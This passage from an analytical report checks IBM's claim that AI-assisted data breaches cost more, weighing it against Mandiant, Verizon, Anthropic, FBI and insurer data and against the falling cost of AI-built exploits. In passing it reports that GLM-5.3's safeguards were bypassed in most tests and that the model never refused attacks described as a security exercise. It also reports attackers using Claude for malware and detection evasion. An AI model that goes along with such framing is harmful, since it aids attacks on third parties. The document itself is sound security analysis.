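An illustrative calculation shows how strong this effect could be. American organizations made up 11% of the sample in 2025. If the same was true in 2026, breaches elsewhere averaged about $4.2 million. Now assume that AI has no effect on costs, but that 25% of the AI-assisted breaches happened in the United States. They would average

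0.25 × $11.5 million + 0.75 × $4.2 million ≈ $6.0 million,

which is almost exactly what IBM reported.

It would take even fewer American victims to explain the cost gap between AI-assisted and other malicious breaches, because each American breach counted in the first group is one fewer in the second. The sample would have included about 36 malicious breaches in the United States. If 18 of them were AI-assisted, American companies would make up 22% of the AI-assisted group but 7% of the other malicious breaches. That difference alone would produce a gap of about $1 million.

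For the country mix to explain the whole gap, attackers would have to have used AI in half of the malicious breaches in the United States, compared with 22% elsewhere. Such a large difference seems unlikely, and IBM would have had a good reason to advertise it. But if 13 of the 36 malicious US breaches were AI-assisted, four more than the average rate would give, the country mix would still explain almost half the gap.

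IBM's main release gives no AI-assisted share for the United States. Its regional releases do so for three other places, and there the share doesn't follow the cost:

| Region | AI-assisted share of malicious breaches | Average cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Benelux | 26% | $7.37 million |
| Britain | 22% | About $4.2 million |
| India | 26% | About $2.9 million |

IBM puts the average cost of a breach in India at 255 million rupees, which this report converts at the rate implied by the 2025 edition. Attackers apparently used AI as often in India as in Benelux, where a breach costs more than twice as much. This counts a little against the idea that they use AI mostly where breaches are expensive, but the share for each place represents only about five to eight breaches.

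The mix of industries could also explain part of the gap. According to IBM, AI-driven attacks were most concentrated in finance, where the average breach cost $6.3 million, and energy, where it cost $5.2 million. The two sectors made up 22% of the 2025 sample. If they accounted for 35% of the AI-assisted breaches in 2026, the difference in mix would produce a gap of about $0.2 million. At the extreme, if the 62% of AI-driven attacks that targeted critical infrastructure all hit these two sectors, it would produce a gap of about $0.6 million.

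These estimates may be too low, because the worldwide average for finance mixes expensive and cheap countries. A breach in finance costs 26% more than the average breach worldwide, but 74% more within Britain (£5.46 million against £3.13 million, by IBM's figures) and 60% more within India. The British and Indian figures are based on small numbers of companies, but they suggest that a bank pays considerably more than other companies in the same country. A few breaches at American banks could therefore raise the average cost of AI-assisted breaches a lot.

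Baker Donelson partly blames AI for the rise in the average cost of a breach in finance, from $5.56 million to $6.29 million. That 13% increase is barely more than the 12% for all breaches. In energy, which along with finance had the highest concentration of AI-driven attacks, costs rose by only about 8%. In entertainment, which IBM didn't single out as a target of such attacks, they rose by about 22%.

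These trends are only a weak test. If a quarter of the breaches in a sector were AI-assisted and each cost $1 million more as a result, the sector's average would rise by $0.25 million, or about 5%. Ordinary variation between two samples could easily hide a rise that small. Still, the sectors that AI-assisted attackers targeted most show no clear sign of an extra cost.

IBM could largely settle whether the choice of victims explains the cost gap by comparing AI-assisted breaches with other malicious breaches in the same country and industry, then averaging the differences. If the gap stayed near $1 million, the choice of victims would not explain it. Many country and industry groups would contain only one or two breaches, so IBM would probably have to combine data from several editions of the report or use broader groups, such as American and non-American finance companies.

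IBM tries to isolate the effects of 30 other factors on the cost of a breach. In the 2025 edition, supply chain breaches raised costs the most, by $227,244, and AI-assisted attacks weren't on the list. An effect of $1 million would be more than four times as large. For 2026, Underhill names supply chain compromises, security complexity and breaches of regulations among the biggest contributors to higher costs. The $1 million figure for AI-assisted attacks looks like a simple difference between two groups, with no adjustment for other factors.

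### Expensive breaches get closer investigation

The gap could also come from how victims find out that an attacker used AI. A company that loses a lot of money has more reason to hire forensic specialists, who are more likely to find a synthetic voice or AI-written code. The specialists' fees also count towards the cost of the breach. Expensive breaches would then be more likely to be classed as AI-assisted even if AI had no effect on the damage.

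An invented example shows that this could reproduce IBM's figures. Suppose 30 of 100 malicious breaches cost $9 million each and the other 70 cost $3.7 million each. Attackers used AI in exactly half of each group, so it made no difference to the cost. But the victims noticed the AI in 11 of the 15 expensive cases and only 14 of the 35 cheap ones:

| What victims reported | Breaches costing $9 million | Breaches costing $3.7 million | Average cost |
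|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted | 11 | 14 | $6.03 million |
| Not AI-assisted | 19 | 56 | $5.04 million |

A quarter of the breaches count as AI-assisted, and they appear to cost $1 million more, although AI added nothing.

The bias could also make the reported gap smaller than the true one. The most capable attackers may both cause the most damage and be the best at hiding their use of AI, in which case their breaches would count as ordinary attacks. Comparing AI-assisted breaches with others that were investigated equally thoroughly would remove most of this problem, but Ponemon would have to record what each investigation involved.

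### Speed and the time to find a breach

IBM attributes the extra cost to speed. In its article on AI-powered adversaries, it argues that faster attacks leave a company less time to detect and contain them, and that this "directly drives higher losses".

AI could plausibly make a breach more expensive when the company would otherwise have caught the attacker in time. If an intruder needs ten days to find and copy the customer database, and the security team notices on the fifth day, the team may save most of the records. With AI, the intruder might finish in one day, before the team notices.

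But the average organization in the 2026 study took 183 days to identify its breach. If a company takes six months to notice an intruder, it makes little difference whether the theft took one day or ten. An attacker's speed should matter most to companies that detect attacks quickly and to ransomware victims, because a faster attacker can lock more computers before anyone disconnects them.

The average breach lifecycle, the time needed to identify and contain a breach, rose from 241 days in 2025 to 247 in 2026, after falling for several years. Identification took two days longer and containment four. Baker Donelson says the increase "likely reflects" the complexity of AI-driven and other multi-part attacks. It may, but a change of 2.5% could also arise because the two years' figures come from different groups of companies.

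A longer lifecycle also can't explain much of the rise in costs, because short and long breaches became more expensive at almost the same rate:

| Breach lifecycle | Average cost in 2025 | Average cost in 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 days | $3.87 million | $4.32 million | 12% |
| Over 200 days | $5.01 million | $5.65 million | 13% |
| All breaches | $4.44 million | $4.99 million | 12% |

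In both years the overall average cost was about halfway between the averages for shorter and longer breaches, so about half of the breaches lasted more than 200 days. That proportion hardly changed, so something else must have made both kinds more expensive.

Slow detection alone does not fully explain the cost of AI-assisted breaches either. Even if every one had lasted more than 200 days and cost as much as other breaches of that length, they would have averaged $5.65 million, about $0.4 million less than their actual average.

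Complicated breaches take longer and also cost more for other reasons. In IBM's published figures, breaches of data spread across several environments, such as a company's own servers and a public cloud, took an average of 256 days and cost $5.39 million. Breaches of data held only on the company's own premises cost an average of $4.56 million, according to Security Management. A company with data in many places could find a breach sooner and still have to pay for a larger clean-up. SecureWorld attributes the cost difference between short and long breaches "almost entirely" to how fast the organization found and closed the gap, and describes them as the same kind of breach in the same industries, but IBM's figures don't support that description.

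Neither IBM's releases nor the published summaries of the report give the time taken to identify and contain AI-assisted breaches, which would be the most useful figure. In 2025, IBM did publish that figure for breaches involving shadow AI. They took 247 days, six more than the average, and cost about $200,000 more.

Indirect evidence from the entry routes that attackers with AI are likely to use shows no sign that AI makes breaches much harder to find. Enzoic gives an average of 254 days for social engineering and 251 for phishing, both slightly above the overall average of 247. But breaches in which someone copied data onto removable media, such as a thumb drive, took 258 days, and that method hardly depends on AI. The phishing average was 254 days in 2025, so it fell slightly while AI tools were improving.

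### How far attackers get

Patrick Fussell of IBM's X-Force gave IT Brew a different explanation, that attackers are very likely "getting further" inside organizations and taking more data, which makes the clean-up more expensive. Asked later in the interview what else might explain the higher costs, Fussell again suggested that AI helps attackers have more impact after they break in, but called this "my guess".

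AI could plausibly make a breach more expensive even if the company noticed it just as quickly as before. If AI helps intruders find their way around unfamiliar systems, the company has more accounts to reset, more computers to rebuild and perhaps more customers to notify.

The average number of compromised records rose by only about 3% in both India (from 38,200 to 39,500) and Britain (from 29,000 to 29,870), so attackers were probably not taking much more data. Costs rose 16% in India but fell 5% in Britain, where IBM suggested that investment in security had helped companies limit the damage.

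However, the record counts are a poor test of Fussell's idea. Ponemon matches organizations by size of breach, which tends to keep the averages stable. The study also excludes very large breaches, so IBM's averages would not include one in which AI helped an attacker steal ten million records.

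## What other evidence says about attackers' use of AI

IBM's 25% figure comes from interviews with victims. Other organizations have investigated break-ins themselves, pooled case records, watched criminals use an AI model, or collected complaints and insurance claims. None of them measured quite the same thing as IBM, so they can't confirm the figure, but some of their results are hard to reconcile with parts of IBM's account.

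### What investigators find after a break-in

Staff at Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, spent more than 500,000 hours in 2025 investigating break-ins for clients. Ten months of IBM's study fell in that year. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reported that attackers were using AI to work faster, but that Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI". Most successful break-ins still came from ordinary human and organizational failures.

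This is consistent with IBM's finding because the two statements use different thresholds for AI's part in a breach. Suppose attackers used AI at some point in 25 of 100 malicious breaches, but only three would have been impossible without it. IBM could report a quarter, and Mandiant could say that AI directly caused hardly any. They could also describe the same breach differently. If a help desk resets a password for a caller with a cloned voice, the victim may report an AI-assisted breach, while an investigator may blame the help desk for not calling the employee back.

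Mandiant's published summaries don't give a percentage for AI-assisted intrusions, and its statement would also be true if attackers had used AI in only 5% of breaches. The summaries are therefore consistent with IBM's figure of a quarter but don't support it.

Mandiant's investigators examine the victim's systems, which gives them better evidence than an interview does. But they can't see what happened on the attackers' own computers, so the AI use they catch tends to happen inside the victim's network. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) describes QUIETVAULT, a program for stealing login details that checked infected computers for AI tools and ran prewritten prompts to make those tools search for configuration files. Companies commonly keep logs for 90 days, but intruders who used a backdoor called BRICKSTORM stayed for an average of 393 days, so evidence can be gone before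 anyone looks for it.

Mandiant also found a large increase in speed that it didn't attribute to AI. In many attacks, one criminal group breaks in and hands its access to another, which then installs ransomware. The median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. According to Kutscher, the groups now cooperate more closely, and the first one often installs the second one's malware during the break-in. A victim could easily mistake this for automation by AI.

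Another of Mandiant's results makes IBM's argument about speed more plausible. The median intrusion in Mandiant's cases went unnoticed for 14 days, compared with an average of 183 days in IBM's study. Part of the gap arises because Mandiant's figure is a median and IBM's is a mean, and because ransomware gangs often announce themselves, which shortens the time to detection. But if many victims notice within two weeks, an attacker's speed matters more than one would infer from IBM's average.

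### How 31% of breaches became "AI-assisted"

The American telecommunications company Verizon compiles case records from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, forensic firms and insurers. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025. Verizon counts a breach only if someone confirmed that data reached an unauthorized party, whereas IBM also counts records put at risk. Verizon's sample is far larger than IBM's, but the records often lack detail, and Verizon does not report what share of breaches involved AI.

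The most widely quoted result in Verizon's report is that 31% of breaches began with an attacker exploiting a software flaw, up from 20% a year earlier. That figure includes breaches whether or not the attackers used AI. It is a share of about 20,000 breaches, because Verizon left out those caused by mistakes or by insiders misusing their access. As a share of all 22,000, it would be about 28%.

Some headlines nevertheless presented Verizon's finding about software flaws as a finding about AI. The headline of Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* stated that AI helped hackers exploit flaws in 31% of recent breaches. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response team, made the same mistake in *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026). The headline of a wire story, Devdiscourse's *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report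 says*, replaced software flaws with AI altogether, although the article described AI's role more accurately.

Verizon's publicity probably caused the confusion. Its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), states that nearly a third of breaches start with exploited flaws "in an AI world". The next sentence is about attackers using AI to exploit known flaws faster, and a hurried reader could combine the two. Verizon also misprinted another number. The *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) correctly states that a typical attacker sought AI help with 15 attack techniques, but the report's web page gives the number as "15%".

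The rise from 20% to 31% in the share of breaches that began with a software flaw has possible causes other than AI, though attackers may well have used AI in some of those breaches. Verizon found that the median organization had to fix 16 flaws from the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, up from 11 the year before. Organizations fully fixed only 26% of them, down from 38%, and the median time to do so grew from 32 days to 43. Since 2020, well before ChatGPT's release, exploited flaws have been the most common way into the networks Mandiant investigates.

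### What an AI company can see

Anthropic can see what attackers ask its model, Claude, to do. For Verizon's report, it analysed 793 attackers it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and February 2026. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) extended the analysis to 832 accounts and a full year.

Anthropic's staff wrote a summary of each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, such as stealing stored passwords or disguising a file so that security software doesn't recognize it. The median attacker sought help with 15 techniques in the first analysis and 16 in the second. A few sought help with 40 or 50.

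Most of these techniques were already common. Verizon counted the known malicious programs and hacking tools that use each one, and the median was 55. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with at most one known example. Verizon concluded that AI was mainly helping attackers automate and scale up methods that defenders already knew how to detect. It added that this assessment might be obsolete by the time it was published, and AI models have improved a great deal since the period the data covers.

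The 2.5% figure also leaves out an important kind of novelty. MITRE's catalogue lists individual techniques but has no entry for an AI agent that carries them out in sequence and decides what to do next. According to Guru and colleagues, the espionage group that attacked about 30 organizations with Claude Code used 30 techniques, and dozens of much less dangerous accounts each used about as many. The group was unusual because it built a system that let Claude link those techniques together.

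Guru and colleagues therefore gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding up points for the attacker's threat profile, how much Claude contributed to the harm, and the observed or potential impact. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Almost all of this rise must have been a shift from low to medium risk, since Verizon reports that under 1% of the 793 attackers were rated high or critical.

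The rise is weaker evidence of growing danger than it may appear. An attacker can score points for writing working malware even if nobody uses it, so a higher score doesn't mean more breaches happened. Guru and colleagues also acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. If Anthropic got better at spotting attackers working inside a victim's network, more of them would have entered the sample. More detailed summaries could also have raised the scores, but they would probably have listed more techniques too, and the median number of techniques was 16 in both halves.

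Guru and colleagues also write that the number of attackers using AI is growing. That is very likely true, but their sample can't show it, because they selected accounts with enough detail to identify the techniques. The sample also leaves out attackers whom Anthropic didn't catch and those who used other companies' models or ran a model on their own computers. And since the analysis starts with attackers, it can't be used to estimate what share of breaches involved AI.

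The data on the 832 accounts help explain why victims and AI companies see AI-assisted attacks so differently. Of those accounts, 67% used Claude to develop malware, whereas malware made up only 19% of the AI-assisted attacks that victims reported to Ponemon. Claude is mainly a tool for text and code, so the accounts would naturally include little voice cloning. But 84% of the attackers also sought help avoiding detection, and such help leaves victims with less to report.

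These findings give some support to Patrick Fussell's guess that AI helps attackers get further after they break in. Between the two halves of the year, requests for help with finding a victim's user accounts rose by 8.9%, and those for help with automated data theft rose by 6.2%. Attackers do both after breaking in. The increases were small, though, and only 54 of the 832 accounts used Claude to move from one computer to another within a network.

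### Checking IBM's deepfakes and phishing

Deepfakes made up 45% of the AI-assisted attacks in IBM's study, or about 11% of all malicious breaches. This is surprisingly high compared with how often other researchers find live impersonation of any kind.

In Mandiant's cases, 11% of intrusions began with voice phishing, with or without a cloned voice. Verizon attributes 6% of breaches to pretexting, in which an attacker builds trust with an invented story, often over the phone. If IBM's sample resembled Mandiant's, nearly every phone attack would have needed a synthetic voice to produce as many deepfake attacks as IBM reports. Pretexting at the rate Verizon found would be too rare to produce that many, even if every case involved a deepfake.

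The figures could differ partly because the organizations counted different things. Mandiant's and Verizon's figures cover only how a breach began, but an attacker can also use a deepfake later, and IBM includes fake images and video. Ponemon's sample may also contain more phone attacks, since voice and text-message phishing made up 17% of the attacks in it. Still, the comparison gives some reason to suspect that victims label ordinary impersonation as deepfakes.

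Attackers also have good reason to phone people without cloning anyone's voice. In simulated attacks on employees, Verizon found that the median success rate was 40% higher by voice or text message than by email, though this result comes from only 35 test campaigns. Growth in phone attacks therefore isn't by itself a sign of growth in deepfakes.

The other sources make it more believable that breaches with AI-generated phishing fell, as IBM's figures imply. Mandiant found that the share of intrusions beginning with email phishing dropped from 14% in 2024 to 6% in 2025. Guru and colleagues recorded 8.6% less phishing activity in the second half of the year they studied than in the first. Attackers may be sending more AI-written emails than ever, while fewer of those emails lead to a break-in.

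Verizon's data is consistent with this. When attackers asked Claude for help getting into a network, 44% of the techniques involved phishing and 32% involved exploiting software flaws. Yet phishing's share of breaches stayed at 16%. Verizon suggests that AI may not be raising the success rate of phishing against organizations, perhaps because fluent English alone isn't enough. This is weak evidence, because the share could also stay the same if phishing and other attacks all became more successful.

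### Complaints to the FBI

The FBI collects reports of online crime from the public and companies. Of the 1,008,597 complaints it received in 2025, 22,364 (2.2%) mentioned AI, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Those complaints involved $893 million (4.3%) of the $20.9 billion in losses. Fake investments accounted for 71% of the AI-related losses.

The complaints about data breaches are the closest match to IBM's malicious breaches, because the FBI includes only cases in which someone broke into a computer system. Of the 3,963 complaints, 60 (1.5%) mentioned AI. At IBM's rate, about 990 would have. Of the 3,611 ransomware complaints, 16 (0.4%) mentioned AI.

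Much of this gap probably comes from how the two organizations collected their information. The FBI applies its "AI related" label when the reported information refers to AI, so a company that suspected a cloned voice but didn't mention it would not count. Ponemon apparently asked its interviewees about AI, and many had already had time to investigate. The FBI's label can also overcount, since a complaint may refer to AI without alleging that the attacker used it.

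The FBI believes that many victims don't notice when scammers use AI. As evidence, it compares the $632 million lost in investment scams in which victims mentioned AI with the more than $8 billion lost in investment scams overall. But the gap could also exist because most of the scammers didn't use AI, so it doesn't show how many victims failed to notice it.

The loss figures allow a rough check of IBM's claim that AI-assisted breaches cost more. The averages below are calculated from the FBI's totals:

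| Type of complaint | Average loss if the complaint mentioned AI | Average loss otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Data breach | $72,000 | $110,000 |
| Business email compromise | $224,000 | $122,000 |

Data breach complaints that mentioned AI involved smaller losses, the opposite of IBM's result. But there were only 60 such complaints, and one more loss of $2.3 million would have erased the difference. The higher average for business email compromise comes from 135 complaints, so a few large frauds could explain it. The losses in these complaints are much lower than IBM's figures, partly because Ponemon leaves out small breaches.

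The FBI can't yet say whether attackers' use of AI is growing, because it didn't use the AI label in its statistics for 2023 or 2024. The 2026 figures will be the first to allow a comparison with an earlier year.

### Insurance claims

Insurers have a financial interest in knowing what causes losses, but the headline results of their claims reports include little about AI. The cyber insurer Coalition (2026) reported that business email compromise and fraudulent money transfers made up 58% of incidents. Social engineering caused 71% of the transfer fraud claims, according to Coalition's *It's Official*. Attackers could have used AI in many of these cases, but sorting claims by type of fraud doesn't show how many.

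Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) draws on claims from January 2024 to June 2026, mostly from medium-sized and large companies. The insurer argues that the outcome of an attack depends mainly on how quickly the victim detects and contains it, whether the attack begins with an automated agent or with a person being fooled. If so, AI would make a breach more expensive mainly by making it harder to contain.

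Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) refers to reports that the frequency of cyber incidents stabilized in several countries in 2025, and attributes this to AI-driven detection and better resilience. The share of incidents that were AI-assisted could still have risen if attackers were adding AI to attacks they would have carried out anyway.

The insurer Chubb puts the average cost of a breach at $4.4 million worldwide and more than $10.2 million in the United States. Both figures match IBM's 2025 averages, so Chubb was almost certainly repeating them, and its figures shouldn't count as independent support for IBM's.

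### The withdrawn 80% estimate

Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, estimated that AI was behind about 80% of ransomware attacks, much higher than IBM's estimate for malicious breaches. Their working paper covered about 2,800 attacks from 2023 and 2024. Two of the authors worked on cybersecurity at the MIT Sloan School of Management, and the other two worked for Safe Security, a cybersecurity company. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, repeated the exact figure, 80.83%, and said that it "isn't theoretical".

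Security researchers then objected that the paper seemed to count an attack as AI-driven whenever the group behind it was known to use AI for anything, and that it didn't explain how its researchers knew which groups did. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* recounts that one critic, Kevin Beaumont, pointed out that companies that respond to attacks keep finding familiar causes, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. MIT Sloan withdrew the paper, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, and said a revised version was coming, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

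Classifying attacks by the group behind them can produce a high percentage from little evidence. If a gang carries out 500 attacks and once asks a chatbot to translate a ransom note, all 500 count as AI-driven. In the FBI's 2025 data, ten types of ransomware accounted for 57% of reported incidents, so finding one use of AI by the operators of each type would be enough to classify more than half of them as AI-driven.

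IBM's figure doesn't have this flaw, because Ponemon asked about individual breaches. But the withdrawn paper shows how much any such figure depends on what counts as AI use. For ransomware alone, the AI share is 0.4% if only cases where an FBI complaint mentions AI are counted, and about 80% if every case involving a group that supposedly uses AI is counted.

### The sources side by side

| Source | What it counts | Period | Result |
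|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | About 331 malicious breaches, from interviews | March 2025 to February 2026 | Victims reported AI in 25% |
| Mandiant | Intrusions it investigated | 2025 | Attackers used AI, but no percentage |
| Verizon | More than 22,000 confirmed breaches | November 2024 to October 2025 | No AI share; 31% of those not due to error or misuse began with a software flaw |
| Verizon, with Anthropic | 793 banned attackers | March 2025 to February 2026 | Median of 15 techniques; under 2.5% of observations rare |
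| Guru and colleagues | 832 banned Claude accounts | March 2025 to March 2026 | Median of 16 techniques; medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% |
| FBI | 3,963 data breach complaints | 2025 | 1.5% mentioned AI |
| FBI | 3,611 ransomware complaints | 2025 | 0.4% mentioned AI |
| Coalition | Cyber incidents among its policyholders | 2025 | 58% email compromise or transfer fraud; no AI share in the headline results |
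| Siegel and colleagues (withdrawn) | About 2,800 ransomware attacks | 2023 to 2024 | About 80% attributed to AI |

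## The argument that attacks get cheaper while breaches get dearer

IBM presents its results as evidence that AI is changing the economics of cybercrime. In the July press release Suja Viswesan, a vice president for security software, said that "AI is making attacks faster and cheaper, while breaches keep getting more expensive." IBM concludes that companies should use AI for defence too. The argument has four premises:

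1. Attacks are getting cheaper and faster.
2. Breaches are getting more expensive.
3. Breaches cost more because attacks are cheaper and faster.
4. Companies that use AI for defence lose less.

Strong evidence from outside IBM's study shows that attacks are getting cheaper, but the evidence that this makes each breach more expensive is weak.

### What an attack costs

According to IBM, "attacks can be launched for thousands while breaches cost millions". Ponemon interviewed victims, who don't normally know what their attackers spent, so the first figure must have another source. In the Japanese version of the release, IBM links that figure to an Axios story, *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). The story covers tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 but offered only to selected organizations because it was so good at finding and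 exploiting software flaws.

The tests measured how fast AI can write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw. When a software company publishes a patch, an update that fixes a flaw, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, then attack computers that haven't been updated. This used to take scarce specialists weeks. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, gave Mythos 21 patches for the core of Windows. It built eight working exploits, each in under six hours. Running the model cost $15,700, or about $2,000 per exploit.

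That price covers one step in an attack. The Windows exploits let someone who already has a limited account on a computer take full control of it. The attacker still has to get that account, find valuable data and copy it without setting off an alarm. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection take time and money too.

Most attackers don't need an exploit to gain extra privileges. *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), from the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, draws on Verizon's data and reports that 83% of the incidents in which attackers gained extra privileges involved no exploit of a software flaw. Stolen passwords, careless settings and accounts with too many permissions often give attackers the same access for free.

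Other tests have produced similar prices. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported Anthropic's first results in April. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports tests that the research group Epoch AI ran on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

| Published | Model | Result | Cost of running the model |
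|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | A thousand searches for flaws in the operating system OpenBSD | Under $20,000 |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | One exploit for Linux | Under $2,000 |
| June 2026 | Mythos Preview | Eight exploits for Windows | $15,700 |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | A working attack on one version of Firefox | About $1,000 once the set-up was ready |

The lowest prices leave out failures and preparation. The search that found the most serious OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which of the thousand searches would succeed. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on their Firefox research, or at least $17,000 for each of the six versions they attacked. That average would have fallen to about $3,000 if they had kept going for a year of weekly releases. They also spent around $100,000 on Google's Chrome browser and never broke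 in. "Thousands" is therefore a fair description of the cost for an attacker who reuses a working method, but too low for one who still has to develop it.

### Prices from after the study

The breaches in IBM's study ended in February 2026, more than a month before Anthropic announced Mythos. Anthropic's best model until then, Claude Opus 4.6, could rarely build exploits on its own. According to Carlini and colleagues, it turned flaws in Firefox into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos succeeded 181 times in the same experiment. Xiao and colleagues think older models could probably have done better with enough time and a good set-up. But few attackers in IBM's study can have paid the prices in the table, so IBM is comparing the cost of attacks in spring 2026 with the cost of breaches from the year before.

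Attacks did get cheaper during the study in other ways, such as automated phishing. A later edition should also show the effect of models like Mythos, because attackers don't have to wait long for something comparable. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, while a closed model is available only through its developer. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months for earlier models, down from six to ten in 2025, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

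Downloadable models are also cheaper. A long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. Their developers can't ban an attacker who runs a private copy. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, but Ament and colleagues had a similar result. The model never refused when they described their attacks on Firefox as a security exercise.

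Some observers doubt that any of this makes much practical difference. Schneier on Security's *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (2026) calls the limited release of Mythos "very much a PR play". Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that Mythos couldn't reliably attack well-defended networks by itself in AISI's tests. Those tests date from April, however, and models have improved since.

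By the autumn, criminals were using AI agents in real attacks. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes a ransomware operation that targeted an estimated 62 organizations. AI agents broke into internet-facing systems and stole data, while people approved the steps.

The same month brought so many newly disclosed flaws and hacks that people called it "Black October". The best-known flaw, PHP2Shell, had existed for about ten years in PHP, a programming language many websites use. Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, presents the month as proof that AI has given attackers an edge. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted.

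In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered an earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos for download in April. At the end of October, Lambert was nervous about the claim but still largely believed it, partly because an exploit alone does no harm. To use the Firefox attack, for example, a criminal must also get people to visit the right web page. Attacks have become cheaper, but it is not yet clear how many more breaches will follow.

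### Why cheaper attacks needn't make breaches dearer

Viswesan's statement that breaches "keep getting more expensive" doesn't match IBM's global average breach cost, which fell in 2025 and is now only about 2% above its 2024 level.

Even if breaches were getting steadily more expensive, cheaper attacks would not be the obvious reason. An attack is worth attempting if

chance of success × attacker's gain > cost of the attack.

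Suppose a successful attack earns a criminal $200,000. If each attempt costs $20,000, it needs a 10% chance of success to break even. If AI lowers the cost to $2,000, a 1% chance is enough. Criminals can then profit from many more attacks, including those that are unlikely to succeed and those on small companies. The money a victim spends on investigators and lawyers doesn't go to the attacker, so it doesn't affect this calculation. Cheaper attacks should therefore mainly increase the number of breaches. If many of the new victims are small, the average cost per breach could even fall.

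Before generative AI, attacks that cost thousands of dollars also led to breaches that cost millions. IBM's specialists once needed 16 hours to write a phishing email, which comes to $1,600 at $100 an hour, and the breaches that followed such emails already cost millions.

IBM's argument would be better if it were about how often breaches happen. If a company's chance of a $5 million breach rises from 5% to 10% a year, its expected loss doubles from $250,000 to $500,000 a year, even though the breach costs the same. That would be a good reason to spend more on defence. But a study of breached organizations can't show whether the chance is rising.

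IBM's figures also show that costs sometimes fell while attackers were using AI. In the 2025 edition, the global average cost of a breach fell by 9%, while AI-assisted breaches already made up 16% of either all breaches or only malicious ones. In Britain, where attackers used AI in 22% of malicious breaches in 2026, the average fell from £3.29 million to £3.13 million, according to IBM. Underhill reports that the worldwide average for healthcare fell from $7.42 million to $6.64 million, though that average probably covers only about a dozen organizations.

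These cases don't prove that AI has no effect on costs, and it may well have made some British breaches more expensive. If 55% of British breaches were malicious, AI-assisted ones made up about 12% of all British breaches. If AI added $1 million to each of those, and had added nothing the year before, it would have raised the British average by about £0.09 million. The average fell by £0.16 million, so other influences would have had to lower it by about £0.25 million, more than offsetting the effect of AI.

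### What defensive AI saves

Security AI and automation include software that sorts through alerts, spots unusual behaviour and disconnects infected computers. Breaches at organizations that used these tools extensively cost an average of $1.93 million less than at those that didn't use them, and ended 65 days sooner, according to Underhill. About 36% of organizations used the tools extensively and a quarter had not adopted them. The comparison apparently omits the roughly 39% in between.

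If this middle group's costs were halfway between those of the other two, extensive users lost about $4.1 million per breach and non-users about $6.1 million. Part of that difference may not be due to AI, because "automation" also covers simple rules, such as locking an account after a suspicious login.

IBM's estimate that the average breach costs $1,100 an hour probably overstates how much of the saving comes from speed. At that rate, 65 days would cost about $1.7 million, which is most of the saving. But IBM apparently divided the average cost by the 183 days needed to identify a breach, leaving out the time needed to contain it. Over the full 247 days, the rate is about $840 an hour. Much of the cost also doesn't build up by the hour. Sending a letter to a customer, for example, costs the same however long the company took to find the breach.

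Comparing IBM's costs for short and long breaches gives a better estimate. Breaches that lasted over 200 days cost $1.33 million more than shorter ones. Each group had about half of the breaches, and the average for all breaches was 247 days, so the two groups' averages must have been at least 93 days apart. The extra cost was therefore at most about $14,300 per day. If costs rise steadily with time, ending a breach 65 days sooner saves at most $0.93 million, just under half of the $1.93 million.

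The rest could come from other benefits of the tools, such as keeping an intruder away from the most valuable data. It could also come from differences between the companies. A company that can run advanced security software probably also has more security staff, newer systems, tested backups and a better idea of where its data is, all of which would lower the cost of a breach even without AI. Such differences are as much a problem when interpreting the cost of AI-assisted breaches.

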